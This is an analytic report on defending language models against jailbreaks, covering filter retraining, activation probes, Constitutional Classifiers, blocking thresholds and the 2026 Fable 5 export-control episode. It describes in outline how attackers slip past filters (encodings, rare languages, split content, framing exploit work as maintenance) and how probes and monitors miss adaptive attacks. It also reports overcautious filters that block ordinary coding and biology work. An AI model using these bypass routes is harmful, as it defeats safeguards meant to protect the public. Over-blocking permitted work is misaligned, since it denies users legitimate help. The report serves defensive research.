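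A full round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which included jailbreaks and harmful subjects that the filter had not covered, such as help with gambling. The retrained filter also did better on other researchers' published attacks, which the system had not trained on. On one that hides requests in mathematical notation, its F1 score rose from 71.5 to 92.4, still below the 97.0 it scored on examples from Sangfor's own traffic.

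The one failure was an attack in a language with little available text. The models that write the training data are weak in such languages, and staff took over after two failed attempts. Peng and colleagues' writing model had similar trouble with ciphers. This limits the method, because attackers favour rare languages and odd encodings, and a developer may not have a model that can write good examples in them. Sangfor's system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that escalate gradually over several exchanges.

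Even a 16-hour repair leaves an attack working for most of a day. Peng and colleagues therefore say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers. Rapid response also works better if attackers test a new jailbreak on mild requests before moving to dangerous ones. A scam operation that depends on a model for weeks loses a lot when the developer blocks its technique on the second day. Rapid response gives much less protection when one answer could cause serious damage, or when an attacker has prepared all the questions and can ask them within hours.

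### Noticing successful attacks

A developer can start retraining the filter only after noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a check too slow or expensive to run during the conversation can still find harmful responses after the model has sent them. Their benchmark supplies the successful attacks directly, so it does not test how many a developer would find.

Piet and colleagues built a check of this kind, which they call active monitoring. It looks only at conversations where the response seems harmful. A model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and replaces the request with ten others, each for a different type of harm. The system sends the ten new prompts to a small test model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the system treats the original prompt as a jailbreak, because the same text has worked with several different requests.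 The system does not treat it as a jailbreak if the test model refuses the new requests or keeps answering the original one.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their data. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while a filter retrained every week caught 10% and 14%. They suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, because it makes too many mistakes to be used to retrain a filter automatically. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single harmful request, because these stop working when the request changes.

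Another approach is to look for prompts unlike any in the filter's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe and average unsafe training prompts. If its distance from the nearer average is greater than that of 99% of training prompts, the system marks it as unfamiliar and uses it to update the filter. In the paper's tests, this caught 95.5% of prompts from ten types of jailbreak.

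AdaptiveGuard did less well when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats. For two kinds of misinformation, it marked none of the prompts as unfamiliar, because they were written in ordinary prose. For the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60%. Measuring distance from the training data works well for detecting prompts with an unusual form, but it can miss harmful requests that are worded normally.

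### Filters that update continually

Piet and colleagues also measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a filter on the first month's data. Over the following nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

A filter retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A filter retrained on human labels caught the same share, and an unchanged filter caught 95.8%. Self-labelling worked here because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's filter could still label most of this week's prompts correctly. However, it needs enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of initial labelled data, the self-trained filter caught 97.3% at a false-positive rate of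 0.3%, while a filter retrained on human labels caught 99.8%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues combined with different harmful requests, so the filter often processed wording it had already encountered. The researchers also assume that attackers do not know about the filter or try to get around it. If the filter misses a new technique, it will label it harmless and then train on that mistake, as the automated attacks showed.

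AdaptiveGuard updates much faster, after each unfamiliar prompt. Yang and colleagues found that it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates per attack type, though encoded text and text translated into Zulu took longer. It remained fairly accurate on ordinary prompts, with an F1 score of about 85. However, all the prompts it learned from were attacks, and the harmless test prompts were in plain English. It may have learned to block any encoded text or Zulu, which would be a serious fault in a service with Zulu-speaking customers.

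Automatic updating also lets attackers interfere with the training data by sending misleading prompts, in the hope that the filter will learn the wrong patterns. For this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, even though this slows the system down.

### Attackers who refine their prompts

Peng and colleagues chose their held-out variants in advance, so none of the attacks was designed in response to the retrained filter. They warn that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might be able to exploit it. Attackers can also target the filter itself, because it is a language model and tends to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues had to add text aimed at Llama Guard 2 to get the many-example attack past it in the first place.

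*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tests a defence that learns during an attack. A small model rewrites each prompt, rather than blocking it as a filter would, before the main model reads it. The rewriting is meant to make harmful intent plain and harmless requests clearer. When the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as an attack and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely next time. The system updates the rewriter after every five prompts.

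They tested it against automated attackers that revise each prompt in light of the model's last response. These figures are for PAIR:

| Model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

The rewriter had not been trained on PAIR attacks, so this is a fair test against an unfamiliar method. The updates clearly helped, but close to a third of the attacks still succeeded, far more than in Peng and colleagues' results against fixed attacks. The two studies used different defences and different harmful requests, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attackers' persistence.

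An attacker who keeps sending slightly different versions of one prompt can also pull the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore compare each update with the recent ones, shrink the part of the new update that points in the same direction to 1% of its size, and leave the rest unchanged. Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 percentage points higher. They also mix in old training prompts, both harmful and harmless. Answers to harmless requests were slightly better than with no defence, although the updates reduced that gain a little.

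Learning from refusals has two weaknesses. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the system treats the mistake as a correct decision and reinforces it. The old harmless prompts can only partly offset this. And an attack that works on the first try produces no refusal, so the rewriter learns nothing from it and the developer has to find it afterwards.

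## Changing what the filter can see

Retraining a filter works when an attack leaves a trace in the text the filter reads, but some attacks leave none. For example, "Keep it cold and out of the light" could be advice about storing insulin or something dangerous, and only the user's question shows which. A filter that reads responses alone can't distinguish the two, and from more examples it will learn only how common each is. In such cases, the developer has to give the filter another input, such as the user's prompt or the model's internal state.

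Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from January 2025, checked prompts and responses separately. The second, from January 2026, reads them together and also uses Claude's internal calculations.

### Training data from a constitution

For the first version, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution on chemical weapons that restricts content such as purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and permits content such as high-school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. It also lists some plainly harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry as permitted, such as making a fake ID, because this filter covers only chemical weapons and the model's own training is meant to handle the rest.

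A language model with no training in refusal then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues multiply this data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, so the filter trains on the same content in many forms. Rapid response starts with one new attack and applies it to many requests. A developer can combine the two methods by adding each new attack to the list of rewriting techniques.

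The permitted categories help the filter catch attacks as well as avoid false positives. Sharma and colleagues found that adding data from these categories made the filters over 40% more robust. They set the threshold to keep false positives under a fixed limit. A filter that flags homework as weapons work needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly downloadable filter whose constitution also sets out legitimate uses alongside the harmful behaviour, including journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

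### Separate filters for prompts and responses

In the first version, the input filter classifies the whole prompt once, and the output filter predicts at every token whether the complete response will be harmful.

Sharma and colleagues had to choose what the output filter should predict from during training. The score at the current token gives stable training. The highest score so far matches real use better, because one high score is enough to end the response, but then the filter learns from only one token at a time and training can become unstable. They moved gradually from the first to the second:

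pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the filter's raw score at token t, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Stopping a response midway helps only if the filter acts before the harmful part appears. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases harmful text had already appeared. An error elsewhere in the system can also let text through after the output filter has correctly flagged a response. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

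The output filter did not see the prompt, so it could miss a harmful response that made sense only alongside the prompt. To address this, Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever its purpose. This reduced the risk, but it could also block a teacher's request for a cipher puzzle, and the system was still exposed whenever the input filter failed to recognize a code.

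### Results of the first version

Over two months, 183 active participants spent at least 3,000 hours red teaming a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports achieved this, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Some of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters, by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by getting very long answers that accumulated points.

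The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real service. Sharma and colleagues then built filters that needed less computation and had a much longer list of permitted content, and tested them on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. With these filters, the model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

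That rise amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Sharma and colleagues note in their post on the work that it was not statistically significant. The filters also affect some users more than the average shows. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge needed to distinguish advanced work from dangerous work.

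In February 2025 Anthropic put the system online for a week and invited anyone to break it. The filters held for five days. By the end, four participants had gotten answers to all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout and gave participants feedback on their progress through an automatic grader, so a real attacker would have had a harder time. Even so, 339 serious participants needed only a combined 3,700 hours or so to find a universal jailbreak.

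### Reading the prompt and response together

In further tests, attackers got past the separate filters with two categories of attack, one that splits harmful content and another that disguises it. Both also make the model perform worse. When Sharma and colleagues applied two such attacks to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. The gap is concerning because attackers may find other variants that reduce accuracy even less.

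The second version replaces the separate filters with a single exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. It checks the prompt first, then, as the model responds, checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. A harmless-looking phrase in the response is much easier to interpret when the filter has also read the instruction that gave the phrase its meaning. Content split into pieces is also easier to detect, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces to answer.

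Sharma and colleagues let their existing input filter read the response as well as the prompt, without training it specially for this. Because its training data had not changed, any improvement came from what the filter read and how capable it was. Those two causes are hard to separate because the old output filter was a smaller model, so responses were now checked by a more capable model that also read the prompt. Using the larger model on every response also raised the cost of filtering by 50%.

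### Passing on only the suspicious exchanges

To reduce computation, Sharma and colleagues put a smaller filter in front of the main one, about a third of its size. The smaller filter reads and scores every exchange. Those with high scores go to the main filter, which decides whether to block them, and the rest continue as normal.

The lightweight first filter can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little extra computation and the user never notices it. Sharma and colleagues could therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the main filter. However, the main filter can't catch an attack that the first one doesn't flag.

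The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange filter alone. Most of that saving came from a newer main filter and better engineering, which together cut compute threefold before the lightweight filter was added. The two-stage design cut it by a further factor of 1.8. The lightweight filter then accounted for about 77% of the total, because it still had to read everything.

### Linear probes

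Claude has already done a good deal of the reading that the cheap filter does. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry what the model has worked out about the text so far. The model normally discards them after use. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

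pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations from all layers at token t, w for the weights, and b for a constant that the probe also learns.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe uses roughly 20,000 times less computation, so the developer can run it on every token of every conversation.

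A probe should also detect some things that a text filter misses. If the model understands a disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain some sign of what the request is about. Chowdhury and colleagues' work on role play fits this, since the models they studied still represented the harm in their activations at the request even when the jailbreak succeeded.

A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, and a filter that acts on every token would then stop a harmless response. In training, Sharma and colleagues therefore average the raw score over the last 16 tokens:

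z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16, where zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all sixteen is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the response continues. Harmful content usually produces high scores over many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. In tests, averaging over much longer stretches made the probe worse. The live system uses a running average for the same purpose because it requires storing only one number.

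Another difficulty is that each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Sharma and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so that tokens with low scores hardly count. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the harmful conversation. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

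On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best probe. This was nearly as good as the main text filter, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the text filter's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two text filters. The probe and the text filter ranked the attacks less alike than the two text filters did, so each could better make up for the other's mistakes.

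The final system runs the probe first and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main text filter. The verdict on that traffic depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter.

### Comparing the four systems

Sharma and colleagues had red-teamers attack each system in turn. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would.

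| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Cost of filtering (separate filters = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's post on the second version, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the exchange filter cut successful attempts by more than half. The rate per query did fall that much, but the counts are too small to show that the filter was responsible. If the first two systems had been equally easy to break, the 15 vulnerabilities would still have split between them at least this unevenly about one time in four. Chance would likewise produce the third system's advantage over separate filters about one time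 in nine, and the final system's about one time in seven.

Combining the results for the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Red-teamers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against systems that read both sides, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate filters. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. That estimate is rough, because one persistent person can send thousands of related queries and the rounds of testing differed. For the last two systems, Sharma and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and extra help should have favoured the attackers, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than the counts suggest.

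Universal jailbreaks show a similar pattern. Four of the attacks on the separate filters answered all eight questions, and participants took 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange filter answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but a footnote reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found none for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Since experts had broken its predecessor, this result is best read as a measure of how much work an attack takes, and a well-equipped team might still find one.

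The savings in computation are much clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange filter and about 28 times less than the original pair. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, which makes it practical for a developer to filter all of a model's traffic.

The refusal rate fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports. Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic throughout December 2025, where it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version. The earlier figure came from a different filter and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues measured separate filters in the same way as the final system, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two systems in between refused fewer queries than the final one. These rates count every blocked query,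 harmful or not, so they need careful reading when attacks are rare.

### Probes on long prompts and unfamiliar disguises

Google has also deployed probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini models. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and ran to about 900,000 tokens.

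A probe's error rates depend heavily on how it combines its scores. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over so much code. Taking the highest point of a moving average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, since a long text offers many chances for a brief false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected learns which tokens to weight most, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

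Google's two-stage filter differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe itself clears prompts with very low scores and blocks those with very high scores. It passes the rest, about 8% of prompts, to a full language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide enough that the two may be equally accurate.

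Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. Google's results only partly support this. On jailbreaks already in circulation, the selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 8.7%. When another model rewrote harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. Their probes read only prompts, so unlike Anthropic's system, they could not catch an attack after the response began.

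### The limits of more training data

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested how much such probes improve with more training data. They trained probes on 20 open-weight models with 32 to a million labelled examples, using two designs, one of them Anthropic's. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

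More labels reduced the error only down to a floor, and the floor depended on the size of the model. For Anthropic's design on the Qwen2.5 family, in a test of telling true statements from false ones, the floor followed a simple rule:

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 on the smallest model and 0.056 on the largest. The largest model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, while the smallest needed 8,200. In other model families, each doubling lowered the floor by between 7% and 24%, and rules of the same form held for detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks.

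Developers of large models can therefore train a useful probe from relatively few examples. But once a probe's error rate is near its floor, training it on more attacks of the same kind will barely help, and the developer needs a better probe design or a second filter. The jailbreaks in these tests were public templates and simple encodings, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the probe.

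The labels can also be more informative. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at the developer Reflection AI that monitors long tool-use sessions for cyberattacks. Anthropic's training gives each exchange one label, but Alfano and colleagues label each short chunk of a session. The probe can then learn that a request was harmful while the refusal after it was not. It also keeps a running memory across tokens, so it can take earlier messages into account.

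This probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. A general-purpose language model that read the text caught 72.7%. On short, isolated requests, language models did better than the probe when false positives had to stay low, so the probe's advantage seems specific to long sessions.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks by an automated red-teamer on Reflection's model. The share that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The red-teamer had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Even then, the probe missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

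## Setting the threshold for blocking

A developer has to choose a filter's threshold for blocking, however much information the filter receives. The threshold determines how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests are blocked. In June 2026, a dispute over one such choice took Anthropic's newest models offline for almost three weeks.

### Scores, thresholds and the trade-off curve

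Suppose a filter scores each exchange from 0 to 1 by how harmful it looks, and the developer blocks any that score above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 stops the attacks that score between 0.3 and 0.5, but it also blocks every harmless request in that range. Raising the threshold lets more of both through. The developer can plot the share of attacks missed against the share of harmless requests blocked for every possible threshold. The resulting curve runs from blocking every exchange to blocking none.

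Changing the threshold moves the filter to another point on the same curve. This is quick and needs no training, but it can't reduce both kinds of error at once. To do that, the filter has to get better at ranking harmful exchanges above harmless ones, which moves the whole curve. Retraining on varied attacks, adding harmless examples in the same style, and giving the filter more text to read are all attempts to do this.

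The figures below are for two invented filters. The scores of harmless and harmful exchanges are each assumed to form a bell curve of the same width, with the two curves farther apart for the better filter.

| Filter | Attacks caught when it blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges | Attacks caught when it blocks 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 95% | 85% |
| Better | 99% | 95% |

Raising the original filter's threshold can cut its false positive rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the share of attacks it misses rises from 5% to 15%. A newly trained, better filter achieves the same cut and still misses only 5% of attacks. A lower false positive rate is therefore evidence of a better filter only if the share of attacks caught on the same test held steady.

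### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, most of a filter's blocks can be wrong, as with the flags from Claude's self-assessment. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful (a rate assumed for illustration), 10 million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter that catches 95% of them blocks 950. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the filter also blocks about 38,000 harmless exchanges, so 2.4% of its blocks are correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges, and 16% of its blocks are correct.

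Both rates come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and since they may count some real attacks, the example slightly overstates the mistakes.

The general formula is:

share of blocks that are correct = (c × h) / (c × h + f × (1 − h))

Here c is the share of attacks that the filter catches, h is the share of exchanges that are harmful and f is the false-positive rate. With c fixed at 95%, the result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

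| Harmful exchanges | Correct blocks at a 0.38% false-positive rate | Correct blocks at 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.9% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes these figures. In the middle row, a filter that caught every attack would raise the share of correct blocks from 2.4% to only 2.6%. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a developer who suspended accounts on that basis would mostly suspend innocent people.

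A filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong, provided a missed attack does much more damage than a wrong block. Let M be the damage from a missed attack, W the damage from a wrong block and p the probability that an exchange is harmful. Blocking makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p is greater than W / (W + M). If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a wrong block, the system should block any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

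With the original filter in the first table, lowering the threshold so that the false-positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.38% stops about 100 more attacks in 10 million exchanges and blocks about 33,000 more harmless exchanges. This is worthwhile if one attack does more damage than 330 wrong blocks, but nobody can measure the relative damage well. The harms also fall on different people, because a developer loses customers over wrong blocks, while most victims of a cyberattack are outsiders. A government and a company may therefore prefer different thresholds even if they agree about how well the filter works.

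### The safety margin on Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 went to the public with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because a filter failure could expose these abilities, the company gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. It accepted that this would frustrate users so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

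Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit writing, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
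| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

The margin covers much of the low-risk class and some of the benign class. It catches harmful requests that happen to score low, and it also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the filter's boundary. If that boundary is set well inside the range of harmless requests, the attacker probably gets only harmless help. To get help writing exploits or ransomware, the attacker needs a jailbreak that goes much further past the boundary.

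At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier example, which counts single exchanges. If a session had 50 exchanges, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a block, about 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one. Real blocks are concentrated among certain users, so a programmer who works on network software may see them daily while most users never do.

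The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the wide margin by arguing that the realistic alternative was not to release Fable 5 at all. Without Fable 5, users who resent getting Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time would have had it all the time. That is a good argument for most customers if Anthropic could not have launched with a narrower margin. It is weaker for security teams, whose work the filter interrupts most.

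### Amazon's report and the suspension

Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had jailbroken the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday, June 12, differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Late that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including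 many of Anthropic's own staff (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night.

The fullest public account of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the research paper. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly requested a security review, but cooperated when they framed the job as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

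Officials saw this as a warning about what else the bypass might reach. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. In his letter, Lutnick raised the possibility that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a similar threat because none was as capable as Mythos. Officials wanted time to strengthen the government's defences first.

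They also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the same complaint in stronger terms.

Anthropic thought the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the suspension, described the flaws as minor, already known and easy for other public models to find. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. The severity scale Anthropic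 published after the suspension gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools. The company also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have them.

Moussouris goes further and denies that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders need a model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests that confirm it works. In her view, no filter can stop Amazon's technique without making the model worse at this work. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. He also gives the counterargument that a model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

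Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that Amazon's findings gave attackers little they did not already have. However, the researchers tested known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, so their test can't show whether the same approach would help Fable 5 find difficult, undiscovered flaws, where its advantage over weaker models should be greatest. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence that it did. The public evidence therefore supports calling the reported results minor, but it is less informative about what else the technique could do.

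The government's choice of remedy was also disputed. Export-control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models remotely, which the regulations do not control, so the Commerce Department may have lacked the authority to act. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the law required no such review.

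### The filter that replaced the first one

The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cyber filter that Anthropic had trained in close collaboration with the government. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

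Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which it is supposed to allow. The company gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders know how well the filter stops one technique but not how many ordinary requests it now blocks.

The new filter performed better on Amazon's technique and worse on everyday programming. This looks more like a shift in the threshold for one kind of request than a better overall trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing legitimate work. It also fits Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. If an attacker and a defender send the same words about the same code, any threshold will block both or allow both unless the filter also uses information that distinguishes them, such as what the user asks for next.

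In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the wider filter hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models, while most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to make their filters overly sensitive so that the government does not single them out. Her argument is strongest for tasks that many models can do, such as those in Amazon's report, and weaker for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, because attackers have no substitute for it yet.

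Nobody has published measurements of how much the new filter slowed defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days of the model's return, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocks on basic biology questions. Anthropic replied that it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately over the following weeks.

### The September revision

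Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1, 2026, again as a single model with two levels of safeguards. The accompanying safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes a cyber filter modelled on the latest Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe followed by a text filter. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful cyber exchanges it had altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks from automated red-teamers. It put most of the weight on long agentic tasks, which it considers the most likely route to widespread abuse.

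Anthropic also changed the filter to let any user ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, because people without the source code are more often attackers. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable.

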